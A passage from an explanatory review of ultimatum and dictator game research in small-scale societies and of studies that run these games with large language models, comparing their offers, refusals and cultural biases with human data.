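The two-tray choice is cruder than the usual dictator game because it allows only an equal split or nothing. In the eight-society study, 54% of adults in Phoenix shared, compared with 20% of both the Shuar and the Hadza. House and colleagues note that these figures are similar to the average gifts of 45%, 34% and 26% in earlier dictator games with Americans, Shuar and Hadza. But the new figures are percentages of people who shared, while the earlier ones are percentages of the stake given away. If 54% of people give half and the rest give nothing, the average gift is 27% of the stake, and if 20% give half, it is 10%. Of these three groups, Americans gave the most in both tasks, but average gifts were smaller in the two-tray choice.

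Adults in the field projects also played anonymously, whereas children in the 2013 study and in Blake's sat face to face with their partners. These children may have been thinking about their reputation or hoping for something in return. This may matter most for the youngest, since three- to five-year-olds shared more than slightly older children when the partner sat opposite, but not in the later study, where the partner was absent.

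### Schooling, testing and growing up

Children who are used to tests might understand the task better or try harder to please the experimenter. As a rough check on understanding, the 2013 study included a practice choice in which both children got either two pieces of food each or one each. Children generally preferred the larger amounts by about the age of five, well before the societies diverged. The age curves for this choice did differ between societies, which suggests that children in some societies were more familiar with such tasks. But when House and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the children who chose the larger amounts, they found the same pattern. Familiarity with testing should also have produced differences in sharing that required no sacrifice, but they found little difference there.

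Differences in how much children value food also do not seem to explain the results, although a sweet may be worth more to a Himba child than to one in Los Angeles. If they did, the societies should have differed just as much when nobody sat opposite and the child only chose between one piece of food and two, but they differed less. Blake and colleagues likewise found the same pattern of refusals with more and less valuable treats.

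Schooling is harder to rule out, because a ten-year-old has usually had more of it than a five-year-old. If schools everywhere taught children to share equally, sharing should rise with age wherever children attend school. Such teaching would not explain why older children in Pune shared less than local adults, but it might explain the Ugandan refusals. Schools can also teach local norms, in which case schooling is one way children learn those norms, not a rival explanation. Blake and colleagues call for experiments within a single population to isolate the effect of schooling.

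General maturity could explain when children's choices change, since older children have more self-control and understand other people better, but not why children in different societies change in different directions. Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, tried to separate the effects of maturity and experience in two villages in the Republic of the Congo, where BaYaka foragers live alongside Bandongo fisher-farmers. Children there see sharing within their own group from infancy, but take part in exchanges with the other group mainly from adolescence. The researchers therefore predicted that children would match adults earlier when sharing with their own group than with the other.

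Their analysis covered 179 children and adults, who made the two-tray choice once for a partner from each group. Contrary to the prediction, both kinds of sharing became adult-like in middle childhood. Lew-Levy and colleagues conclude that regular contact with the other group lets children learn both norms at similar ages. The result could also reflect a general change in middle childhood that makes children more willing to follow norms they already know. The experiment was too small to detect a difference in timing of less than about a year. The analysis also assumed that the youngest children in both groups start out equally likely to share, so it could not test that part of the theory.

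The researchers also asked 66 adults how they had learned to share. Most Bandongo remembered people telling them what to do, while most BaYaka said they had watched others and copied them.

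## Whether game behaviour matches everyday sharing

If people grow up learning local rules for sharing, they should follow those rules when they share meat, work and money as well as in a game. Henrich and colleagues thought they saw play in games match everyday sharing in several societies in the first field project.

### Fundraising, whales and meat

Besides the ultimatum game, the Orma of Kenya played a public goods game, in which they paid into a common fund that the experimenter increased and shared out equally. Henrich and colleagues report that players immediately compared it to a harambee, the collection that Orma households make when their community wants a road or a school, and named it "the harambee game". Players contributed 58% of their money on average, and a quarter of them contributed all of it.

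When a whaling crew in Lamalera, Indonesia, brings in a large catch, one person divides it into set portions for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others. The ultimatum game stake there was worth ten days' wages, so splitting it may have felt to players like dividing a whale. Most proposers offered half, and most of the others offered more.

Aché hunters in Paraguay take no share of the meat from animals they kill. The other households divide it equally. Hunters often leave an animal outside the camp for someone else to find, to avoid seeming boastful. In the ultimatum game, 79% of Aché proposers offered 40% or 50% of the stake.

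The Hadza of Tanzania also share meat widely, but they complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait outside camp until dark to sneak meat home. They share because they fear gossip and ostracism. Henrich and colleagues see the same pattern in the ultimatum game, where many proposers tried to avoid sharing and several responders punished them by rejecting their offers.

### Why a resemblance proves little

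Researchers generally noticed the parallels between game behaviour and everyday sharing after they knew the results. Every society has many customs, so almost any result will resemble at least one of them. For example, if the Hadza had offered half, their widespread meat sharing would have seemed a good explanation.

The parallels are also loose. An Aché proposer who behaved like a hunter would have given away the whole stake. A custom of giving set portions to a harpooner and a sailmaker is not a rule for splitting something in half. Kim Hill also explained the ultimatum game to Aché players by comparing it to how they divide the fat of game animals, so their offers can't show that they would have made the connection themselves.

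*Collective Action in Action* (Gurven and Winking, 2008) gives an example of how easily such explanations can change. In 1999 the Tsimane village of Cachuela made the lowest contributions of any village in a public goods game. This was surprising because its people visited, worked and shared with each other more than people in other villages did. Two years later the village split up after a violent fight, and the low contributions began to look like a sign of distrust. The game could therefore seem misleading or accurate, depending on whether an observer knew only about the sharing or only about the fight.

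The Orma case is stronger because the players themselves compared the public goods game to a harambee, and the researchers could test a consequence of that comparison. The Orma expect richer households to give more to a harambee, and richer players did put more into the public goods game. They did not make larger offers in the ultimatum game, which the Orma had not compared to a harambee. The evidence is still modest. Only 24 men played the public goods game, and the researchers looked for effects of wealth in 12 sets of results, so at least one effect could easily have appeared by chance.

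### Watching the players outside the games

Gurven and Winking compared individual Tsimane players' decisions with records of their daily lives. People in Cosincho, a village of about 215, played the dictator and ultimatum games late in 2002. Over the surrounding year, observers visited families for three hours at a time, noting every half hour what people were doing and asking who had supplied any food they were eating. The researchers also recorded which men helped dig a village well. Everyone could use the well whether or not they had worked on it, and 19 of the 41 eligible men worked at least once.

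| Everyday behavior | People compared | Dictator gifts | Ultimatum offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days worked on the well | 18 | No link | No link |
| Share of food that went outside the nuclear family | 14 | No link | Larger offers (p = 0.04) |
| Time spent visiting | 34 or 35 | No link | No link |
| Number of companions from outside the family | 34 or 35 | No link | No link |
| Beer served to visitors | 34 or 35 | No link | No link |
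| Beer drunk at other people's houses | 34 or 35 | Smaller gifts (p = 0.06) | No link |

In another village, Fátima, people played the third-party punishment game. A week later, a priest asked everyone to bring food for a feast. Members of ten households contributed food or help, while adults from 34 households ate. Dictators who helped with the feast had not given significantly more in the game than those who did not.

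Gurven and Winking ran 20 tests, including some on minimum acceptable offers. They calculated that about 13 should have been significant if game play and everyday behavior had a moderate correlation of 0.4, and about five if the correlation was only 0.2. They found two, the number expected by chance at the lenient 10% threshold used in that calculation, and neither survived a correction for the number of tests. The tests were not independent, because several used the same offers, so the count is only a rough guide. It makes a moderate link unlikely but does not rule out a weak one.

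The everyday behaviours mostly did not predict each other either. Only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated: men who worked more on the well also served more beer. A person's dictator gift and ultimatum offer, by contrast, were correlated. If the Tsimane who share food are not the ones who dig wells, there may be no general trait of generosity for a game to measure, which may partly explain why the games did not predict everyday behaviour. Some of the behaviours were also poor measures of generosity. For example, someone may visit neighbours often because the neighbours serve good beer.

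Gurven and Winking summarize an earlier study of the Aché that also found no relationship between how much food people shared and their ultimatum offers or public goods contributions, even when the public goods game was played in the open. They cite one study that did find a weak but significant link between gifts in a donation experiment and real donations to charity, although the experiment closely resembled the behavior it was meant to predict.

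### The Ju/'hoansi after the game

In 2004 Polly Wiessner ran both games in three Ju/'hoansi villages in Namibia and followed what happened to the money. Wiessner published the results in 2009, and Peaceful Societies, a website about peoples with little violence, describes the study in detail. Each player had $10 to divide with an anonymous person from their village. The players insisted on a minimum gift of $1, because otherwise it would not really be a game of giving.

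Players gave little in the dictator game and even less in the ultimatum game, which followed immediately. Some who had given $4 or $5 in the first game cut their offers once they realized that nobody would know. In one village, people said afterwards that everyone should be happy with a dollar or two, since nobody could tell who had given what. One person added that a large gift might go to someone who had been stingy.

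Over the next few days, some villagers travelled to town with their own winnings and other people's. They pooled the food they bought and shared the cooked meals equally, although some had contributed more than others. They left out a group who had failed to share a goat properly, and criticized them loudly during the meal. The two sides fought the next day, and the excluded group moved away.

According to Wiessner's abstract, reprinted in Cognition and Culture's *Do economic games tell us something about real behaviours?*, players who were generous and punished others in everyday life were stingy and did not punish in the games. Wiessner concludes that anonymity removed the institutions and emotions that normally govern sharing. Keeping the money may also have been less selfish than it looks. A player who kept $9 and bought food for a common meal still shared it but could decide who ate,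 whereas an anonymous gift might have gone to people the player would not have chosen.

### People who did not know they were playing

Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (*Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, 2013) ran a dictator game in Las Vegas with people who, unlike the Ju/'hoansi players, didn't know they were in an experiment. A man approached someone waiting alone at a bus stop, said he was late for a ride to the airport and handed over $20 in casino chips. A second man stood nearby, talking on the phone. In one version, the first man mentioned that the chips could be split with the second man. None of the 60 people in the two versions gave the second man anything, so the true rate of giving in that situation is unlikely to be above 5%.

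In a third version, people at the same bus stops knew that they were taking part in a study, and most of them gave some chips, according to *Winking and Mizer (2013) on a Field Experiment with the Dictator Game* (2016). The researcher could not see their choices, so being watched by the researcher does not explain their giving. The procedure quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Are all dictator game results artifacts* had players divide the chips between a "keep" envelope and a "give" envelope while the researcher's back was turned, then add fake chips so that both envelopes would feel about the same.

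The groups also differed in ways other than whether they knew about the study. A commenter on Decision Science News (2013) objects that laboratory dictators hear about a second person who has also turned up to take part, whereas the man at the bus stop was a stranger. Giving him chips also meant starting a conversation, which many people avoid, while those who knew about the study only had to fill an envelope.

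By contrast, *From the Lab to the Field* (Stoop 2012) found similar behaviour inside and outside an experiment in the Dutch city of Tilburg. Residents received a transparent envelope, apparently misdelivered, containing €10 and a card thanking a university volunteer. Half of the 40 residents sent it on. Students and other residents who knew they were in an experiment faced the same choice and returned the envelope about as often. Groups of 40 are too small to reliably detect a difference of 20 percentage points, but large enough to detect a drop to zero outside the experiment.

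The two results are compatible because different rules apply. The Dutch money had someone else's name on it, so keeping it was close to theft. The chips belonged to whoever received them, and few people think they owe a nearby stranger a share of a windfall. The dictator game is more like the bus stop experiment than the envelope one, except that the experimenter presents dividing the money as the purpose of the session. If that is why people give, differences in giving between societies may partly reflect different ideas of how to behave when a visiting researcher hands out money.

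### What players thought they were doing

If players look for a familiar situation to guide them, changing a game's description should change their choices even when the payoffs stay the same. Henrich and colleagues cite experiments in which people contributed less to a public goods game when it was called the "Wall Street game" than when it was called the "community game". The effect can also depend on where people come from. In one experiment, certain descriptions strongly affected cooperation among Japanese students but not among Americans.

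In a 2007 study of Samburu herders in Kenya, Carolyn Lesorogol found that describing the dictator game as a familiar sharing situation changed how much people gave. Samburu players in the second field project gave 40% on average, but they played without any such description, so that figure can't be read as what Samburu think is fair in general.

The Shuar of Ecuador show why a general measure of cooperation may not exist. Barrett and Haley, in *Economic Game Behavior Among the Shuar*, report that families share hunted meat widely but mostly eat their own garden crops. They also join mingas, communal work parties to clear a field or build a house, and scold those who stay away. Yet when the World Bank paid for a sugar cane plant in the village, a growers' cooperative modelled on the minga collapsed within a year. Barrett and Haley suggest that Shuar norms of cooperation apply to particular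 activities and don't automatically extend to new ones.

Shuar players confirmed in interviews afterwards that they had not expected anything like the games. Many Tsimane players told Gurven that the games reminded them of nothing, although others thought of various situations from daily life. The Sursurunga of New Ireland also disagreed about whether the dictator game resembled customary life, and those who saw a resemblance were more likely to give about half. Players in the same village may therefore be following different rules, or none.

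Henrich and Henrich found that in Fiji, players' status, position in the village's social network and relatedness to other villagers were not important predictors of their decisions. If players had treated the anonymous partner as a typical neighbour, those with many relatives in the village might have given more.

### What the games measure

Henrich thinks the games measure norms for brief dealings with strangers. If so, a person's offers need not match how they treat relatives and neighbours, and the Tsimane and Aché results are not surprising. But people also share whales and meat with others they know, so on this view that sharing is not good evidence either. Henrich can't count the matches with village life as support while dismissing the mismatches as irrelevant.

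In 2005, Henrich and colleagues suggested more cautiously that people might have general dispositions, such as fair-mindedness, or might look for the closest everyday situation and follow its rules. Comparisons between whole societies give some support to general dispositions. In the six societies that played both ultimatum and public goods games, those with higher ultimatum offers also contributed more to public goods (a correlation of 0.79, though p = 0.06). The results for Orma wealth favour rules tied to particular situations.

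Nicolas Baumard and Dan Sperber argue that anonymous games are strange everywhere, and that people in different societies may play differently because they understand the situation differently, not because they care more or less about fairness. The economists Steven Levitt and John List emphasize the presence of an experimenter, a cue in almost every experiment. If either argument is right, gifts should change with the description of the game and the setting, as they did among the Samburu and in Las Vegas. Stoop's envelope experiment is evidence against the idea that being studied generally changes people's behaviour.

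The difference between the Achuar and Quichua of Ecuador is hard to explain by how players interpret the game. John Patton invited both groups to play by calling a minga. They had the same cue, experimenter and pool of partners, yet their offers differed by 18 percentage points. A minga may mean something different to each group, but unless researchers say in advance which situation players will have in mind, this explanation can fit any result. The same is true of the parallels with sharing whales and meat.

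Pisor, Gervais and colleagues (2019) defend the games differently, arguing that a mismatch with everyday behaviour may be informative. In daily life, generous people may have nothing to spare, and stingy people may not dare to refuse. A game reduces both constraints and can reveal preferences that observation would miss. The Ju/'hoansi fit this account well, as they gave less when their neighbours couldn't see them. The Las Vegas result is harder to fit, because people gave nothing when no neighbours were watching and they didn't know they were in an experiment. When people know they are in a game, their giving may therefore reflect social pressure as well as private preference.

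A better test of Henrich's view would compare offers with how people in the same communities treat real strangers. For example, a visitor could overpay at market stalls and record how often the seller returns the difference. If the games measure norms for dealing with strangers, sellers should return the money more often in communities that make high offers. If offers depend mainly on what the game reminds people of, there is no reason to expect this pattern unless the game reminds them of trade.

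## How language models play the two games

Researchers have also run both games with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model reads the rules as text and writes its decision. Because its answers vary partly at random, researchers usually ask the same question many times. This work began around 2023, when Aher, Arriaga and Kalai used models to imitate the participants in published human experiments. Horton proposed the same use for classic economics experiments that year and reproduced several well-known findings, according to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026). In another early study, Brookins and DeBacker found that GPT-3.5 was fairer than people in the dictator game, as quoted in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026). More recent studies cover many more models and test how much the answers depend on wording.

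### Equal splits without a persona

The simplest test gives a model the rules but no persona to play. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to act as dictators, normally with $10 to divide. They wrote the request in ten neutral wordings and sent each one ten times, for up to 100 answers per model. Most models typically split the money equally. When they didn't, they tended to give away more than half, and only Qwen 2.5 7B leaned towards keeping more. By comparison, people in Engel's pooled experiments gave 28% on average.

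In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, which gave an average of 46.4 of 100 units.

Ultimatum offers vary more between models. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with 12 small models that anyone can download. Each played 300 one-shot games over 100 points, except R1-Distill, which played 150:

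| Average ultimatum offer | Models |
|---|---|
| 20% to 22% | R1-Distill 7B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B |
| 40% | Qwen2.5-14B |
| 47% to 51% | Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3 mini, Mistral 7B, Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B |
| 60% | Qwen2.5-7B |

Seven of the 12 models offered about half, but the models' offers spanned a wider range than the average offers in the first field project. Size doesn't explain the differences. Qwen3-8B offered 22%, while the next smaller and next larger models in the same family offered exactly half.

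A single model's offers vary very little. For five of the models, the standard deviation of the average offer across runs rounds to zero. Each run had 50 games, so if the games were independent, individual offers had a standard deviation below about 3.5 percentage points (0.5 × √50). Even the Gusii, whose offers were unusually similar, had a standard deviation of five points. A hundred answers from one model are therefore more like a hundred answers from one person than one answer each from a hundred people.

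The gap between ultimatum offers and dictator gifts also seems smaller for models than for people. In pooled human experiments, average ultimatum offers are 12 to 16 percentage points higher than average dictator gifts, depending on which meta-analyses are compared. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four models with human players. GPT and DeepSeek gave more than people as dictators but did not offer significantly more as ultimatum proposers, so their gap was probably smaller than the human one. Qwen was more generous than people in both games. Llama 3.1 8B offered 47% in Bin Tareaf's ultimatum game, almost exactly what it gave as a dictator in Zhang's experiment, though the prompts differed, so the comparison is rough. But when a dictator gift is already half, the possibility of refusal gives little reason to offer more.

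Zhang and colleagues also looked for a common cause inside Llama. They identified patterns of internal activity that distinguished generous from selfish answers in the dictator game, then strengthened or reversed them while the model played other games. The change that raised dictator gifts also raised ultimatum offers and minimum acceptable offers, and the reverse change lowered all three. Changing the patterns had almost no effect on the model's answers to three number puzzles. In this model, then, generosity and refusal depend partly on the same patterns of activity. Across the 15 populations in the second field project, by contrast, dictator gifts had no apparent relationship with the lowest offers people would accept.

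Evidence on larger commercial models is more limited. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% in the ultimatum game, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. However, most games lasted ten rounds with the same partner, so a proposer could react to earlier refusals. The most advanced models played each preset opponent only once, and apparently faced just three opponents in the ultimatum game. The trial counts for the two halves of the experiment also add up to about 57,900, not the stated total of 51,906. These results give some reason to expect differences between companies' models, but they don't reliably show how large those differences are.

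### Which offers models refuse

If a model plays both roles and always offers half, researchers never see how it would respond to a low offer. Bin Tareaf therefore showed every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100. Qwen3-8B accepted all of them. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 refused nearly all of them, including equal splits. Gemma 2 had offered only 22 points as a proposer, so it would have refused its own offers. The threshold for accepting an offer was 50 points for Mistral and 25 for Qwen3-14B. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, three of the four models, all but DeepSeek, were willing to accept less than people were.

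In a second version of the game, responders received 40 points if they refused an offer. This tested whether models work out their answers or repeat what they have read about people. A responder who wants points should refuse anything below 40, while one who copies the usual human threshold would refuse only offers below about a third of the total. Their answers differ only for offers between roughly 30 and 40 points.

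When a refusal earned 40 points, R1-Distill refused more than 95% of offers of 10 to 37 points and accepted offers of 40 or more. It was the only model in the group with special training in step-by-step reasoning. Two models moved their thresholds part of the way towards 40, and two moved them away from 40. Qwen3-8B still accepted every offer, even 10 points.

Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, which left it seven and three points worse off than refusing would have. Bin Tareaf considers this the clearest case of a memorized human threshold. But the model had no threshold in the ordinary game, where a memory of the published results should have been most useful. A mistake in working out the new payoffs could also explain its answers.

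### System prompts and personas

Companies usually place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before anything the user writes. Einwiller and colleagues repeated their dictator game with eight different system prompts. One was empty, three were very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four were long prompts associated with the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots. The short prompts made little difference to most models. DeepSeek's long prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3 70B markedly more generous, and Grok's had a similar effect on all of these except DeepSeek. Claude's prompt had little effect.

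This is good evidence that instructions with no obvious connection to sharing can change how much a model gives. It is less clear which models are affected, because Einwiller and colleagues also write that Llama changed little between system prompts and that DeepSeek stayed close to an equal split in every setting, which contradicts their list of models that became more generous.

Even trivial changes to the prompt sometimes affected how models played. Gemini gave away far more when the money was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people tend to become less generous. In the ultimatum game, Bin Tareaf found that rearranging information the model already had moved the average offer by up to 48 points in Qwen3-8B and 49 in Qwen3-4B, but barely changed the offers of several other models. The Qwen shifts come from only two runs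 of 50 games per version, but they are far larger than the differences between most human societies.

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a particular kind of person. Zhang and colleagues changed a single word, describing the decision-maker as either generous or selfish. As dictator, Llama gave 49.1% of the money when described as generous, 22.1% when described as selfish, and 46.4% with no description. Its default was therefore almost the same as the amount it gave as a generous person. The amount it gave as a selfish person was somewhat less than the average person gives.

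### Playing as members of other societies

In a more demanding test, a model plays as someone from a particular place, and researchers compare its choices with those of people there. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) gave simulated players profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. In a single round, they offered 41% on average, close to the 40% that Oosterbeek and colleagues found in pooled human experiments, and low offers were much more likely to be refused. But one overall average can't show whether simulated people from different countries differ in the way real ones do.

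González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, made a direct comparison possible. They collected web pages about six small-scale societies, including articles from Wikipedia and National Geographic, and had a model turn them into a cultural profile of each. They then told GPT-3.5 to answer as a representative member. Instead of naming an offer, the model said yes or no to each possible offer from nothing to the whole stake, 100 times each. Five of the societies also took part in the first field project:

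| Society | People's average offer | People's refusals | Model agrees to offer half | Model agrees to offer 60% | Model refuses 20% | Model refuses half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 26% | 1 of 21 | 56% | 75% | 58% | 43% |
| Hadza | 33% | 13 of 55 | 40% | 65% | 86% | 17% |
| Tsimane | 37% | 0 of 70 | 30% | 38% | 63% | 41% |
| Orma | 44% | 2 of 56 | 42% | 63% | 74% | 46% |
| Aché | 48% | 0 of 51 | 29% | 51% | 71% | 39% |

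The simulated proposers' choices do not support González Bonorino and colleagues' conclusion that simulated players qualitatively resemble real ones. Of these five peoples, the real Machiguenga offered the least and the real Aché the most, but the simulated Machiguenga were the most willing to offer half and the simulated Aché the least willing. The offers that each simulated group agreed to make average 55 to 58%, while the real groups' averages range from 26% to 48%.

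The simulated responders matched real ones better, at least in how the groups ranked. For offers of 10 to 30%, the simulated Machiguenga accepted 46% and the simulated Hadza 23%, and real Machiguenga were also more willing than real Hadza to accept low offers. But the model did not clearly reproduce the difference between the Hadza, who often refused low offers, and the Tsimane, who never did. The simulated Hadza accepted 23% of low offers and the simulated Tsimane 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), although the paper's text calls it significant.

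The simulated players also refused offers far too often. Real Tsimane and Aché players accepted every offer, while the simulated ones refused about 40% of equal splits. González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the online profiles may reflect more recent contact with markets. That would not obviously explain the refusals, because Henrich's analysis of the second field project linked market integration to larger offers, not to more refusals. One simulated Hadza player refused an offer of 60% because it would mean getting more than the proposer. The model seems to have applied the profile's description of an egalitarian people too literally.

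The dictator game results are hard to interpret. In the prompt, an experimenter proposed a gift of a certain size, and the model had to answer whether the player accepted this distribution. The prompt did not explain what would happen if the player refused. The model accepted only 178 of 6,600 proposals, and it usually refused whether the proposed gift was nothing, half the stake or all of it. The researchers describe the simulated Yanomami, a people of the Amazon with no field data for these games, as close to purely selfish because these players accepted only four of 1,100 proposals. However, the players also refused to keep the whole stake 99 times out of 100, and a selfish dictator would have agreed to keep it.

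GPT-3.5 is an old model, and better prompts might produce better results. González Bonorino and colleagues report comparable answers from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but those models are also several generations old.

### Bargaining in four languages

Another way to look for cultural differences is to change the language of the game instead of describing a culture. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku play a version of the ultimatum game in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. In each language, every model played each of the others 30 times in each role, for a total of 360 games. The players could exchange several messages, so the first offer was not always final.

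With four languages there are six pairs to compare on every outcome, and some differences will look significant by chance. Sinha and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which raises the bar for each test to limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results:

| Language | Average first offer | Acceptance rate | Compared with English, after correction |
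|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3% | 93.1% | |
| Gujarati | 43.2% | 84.4% | Lower acceptance (p = 0.002) |
| Hindi | 45.1% | 88.3% | No significant difference in either |
| Punjabi | 38.0% | 86.7% | Lower offers (p < 0.001) and lower acceptance (p = 0.014) |

First offers in Punjabi were also significantly lower than those in Hindi and Gujarati, and negotiations lasted about half a turn longer in all three Indian languages than in English. The lower acceptance rate in Hindi was significant before correction (p = 0.03) but not after (p = 0.06). The difference between proposers' earnings in English and Gujarati also lost significance after correction. Proposers earned more in Punjabi than in Gujarati, and this was the only difference in earnings that remained significant.

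The English players received no instruction about language, while players in the other three languages were told to speak and bargain only in that language. This instruction could itself have made them bargain harder, which weakens the comparisons with English. The instruction cannot explain why Punjabi offers were lower than Hindi and Gujarati ones, because all three groups received it. Sinha and colleagues also tried three other wordings, including one in the target language's own script, and Punjabi offers remained the lowest each time.

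Despite the lower acceptance rates, the two players' average earnings add up to about 98 units in English and 94 in Gujarati. If each game had 100 units to divide, most games in which the second player did not accept must still have ended in a deal.

Sinha and colleagues warn that the differences reflect patterns in training text, not the customs of people who speak these languages. The models may also handle Punjabi less well than English. Careless translation is another risk. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), a study of a cooperation game, the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the outcomes as penalties but told the model to maximize a reward. The researchers therefore do not attribute the differences they found between languages to language or culture.

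### Published results, imaginary money and trained answers

A person who plays the ultimatum game for the first time usually doesn't know what other people have done. Language models have probably been trained on many descriptions of the game and its results, so when their average offer looks human, they may be reproducing published results. The evidence that they simply recite these results is mixed. Bin Tareaf asked models whether they recognized each experiment, and their answers did not predict how they played. GPT-3.5 also failed to reproduce the low Machiguenga offers, although Henrich had published them more than two decades before the test. But a model can learn a general pattern, such as that people offer a little under half, without being able to name its source or reproduce the results from a particular village.

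The money is also imaginary, so a model loses nothing by giving away the whole stake. Payment matters for people too, since Forsythe and colleagues could replicate their ultimatum results only when they paid the players. Unpaid human players would therefore be a closer comparison for a model than the paid ones in most experiments. Because a model also loses nothing by refusing a low offer, its refusal isn't evidence that it would give up anything to punish unfairness.

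Chatbots may split money equally because developers train them to give answers that people approve of, and an equal split is easy to defend. Einwiller and colleagues list this among several possible explanations for the equal splits they found. Another is that the models have no self-interest. Affonso found that Anthropic's models mentioned fairness two to three times as often as other companies' models when explaining their decisions, but training is only one possible reason for that.

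Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, studied the effect of this training more directly by comparing 120 base models, which have learned to predict text, with versions of the same models trained further to match human preferences. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the base models predicted people's choices better in nearly ten comparisons for every one in which they did worse. The further-trained models were better at predicting choices in one-shot textbook games, where people more often do what theory recommends.

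The ultimatum and dictator games usually last one round, so this result doesn't show that the extra training makes models worse at imitating people in them. Such an effect is still likely in the dictator game, because an equal split is widely seen as fair but only 20 to 30% of people choose it. Testing the same model with and without the extra training, using the same wording of the dictator game, would show how much of the equal splitting comes from that training.

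## Whether models trained on human text inherit one fairness convention

Suppose two AI models from different companies have to divide a sum of money for their users and can't agree on a rule beforehand. The argument that they will treat the same split as fair has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People everywhere share one convention for dividing things fairly.
2. The text that people write records this convention.
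3. Training preserves it, including the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.
4. Different models will therefore apply the same rule.

Offers in the field studies differ widely between societies and even between villages of a single people. This evidence counts only against the first premise, that humans share one fairness convention. Models could still share one. If most training text comes from a few similar societies, all models could learn the convention of those societies. Developers might also train every chatbot to favour equal splits, whatever the text contains.

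### Whose views models reflect

Training text comes disproportionately from some societies. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) point out that people outside rich Western countries are less likely to be literate or to use the internet, and that English dominates language technology. To see whether this affects a model's answers, they asked one of OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey, 1,000 times each, and compared its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 countries with data on cultural distance from the United States, the similarity fell as that distance grew (a correlation of −0.70).

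On some dimensions of the survey, the model's answers were unlike those of any human population, so it wasn't simply reproducing American opinion. Atari and colleagues suggest that training a model to avoid harmful content may make it less like people in general.

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models, and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On questions from the World Values Survey, the models' ratings had a correlation with Americans' ratings about 0.30 higher than with Chinese people's ratings. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese made little difference.

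Part of this lean may come from the measure. On the other survey, even the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. But the lean was much larger for all 20 models, so the measure doesn't fully explain it.

This is the best available evidence that models from different developers converge. However, the questions covered topics such as loyalty, divorce and the death penalty, and none were about how much to offer a stranger. Two models can both resemble Americans in their answers to these questions and still divide money differently.

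Models seem poorly equipped to learn many conventions instead of one and use whichever suits the other player. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Aliah Zewail and colleagues asked models to predict how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral survey. The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere, with the largest errors for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. They also underestimated how much people in most countries value equality. Asking in local languages did not remove the bias against non-Western countries.

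### The same questions in nine languages

If text records local norms, a model might apply different norms in different languages. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, had six models rate how acceptable actions were on a scale from 1 to 5, in nine languages including Danish and Bengali. In some scenarios, such as paying an official informally to get a permit, the answer depended on how well public institutions work. The control scenarios were private dilemmas about deception, loyalty and fair division.

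When the scenarios stated the institutional problem explicitly, answers varied no more between languages than they did in the controls. When a second study only implied the problem, answers varied more than in the controls (p = 0.007), but the main planned comparison, between the implicit and explicit versions, was not significant (p = 0.086). The differences between languages did not reliably track the quality of institutions where those languages are spoken. They did so only after Powdthavee excluded Chinese, a decision made after seeing the results.

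Powdthavee concludes that the training meant to make chatbots safe and helpful suppresses local norms when a prompt contains an obvious cue. That would help explain how models could agree when people don't. But the study did not compare models before and after this training. The implicit scenarios also came in one translation per language, while the others came in two. If the averages combined both translations, quirks of wording would partly cancel out, making the controls look more uniform than they are.

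The control scenarios are the most relevant to fairness, and their ratings varied least between languages on average, as one would expect if models had a single convention for sharing. However, only three of the nine were about fair division. Models could also all rate a division as unfair but differ on what the right shares would be.

Differences in a model's answers between languages may not come from culture. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position that models treat as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt. But the languages that shifted in similar ways often belonged to different civilizations, and no language leaned the same way on every topic.

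### Why halving a windfall proves little

In most ultimatum and dictator games the money is a windfall, so several fairness rules lead to the same split. If two people find 12 coins together, dividing them equally gives each person six. So does dividing by work, because neither did more than the other, and dividing by need, if nobody knows who is poorer.

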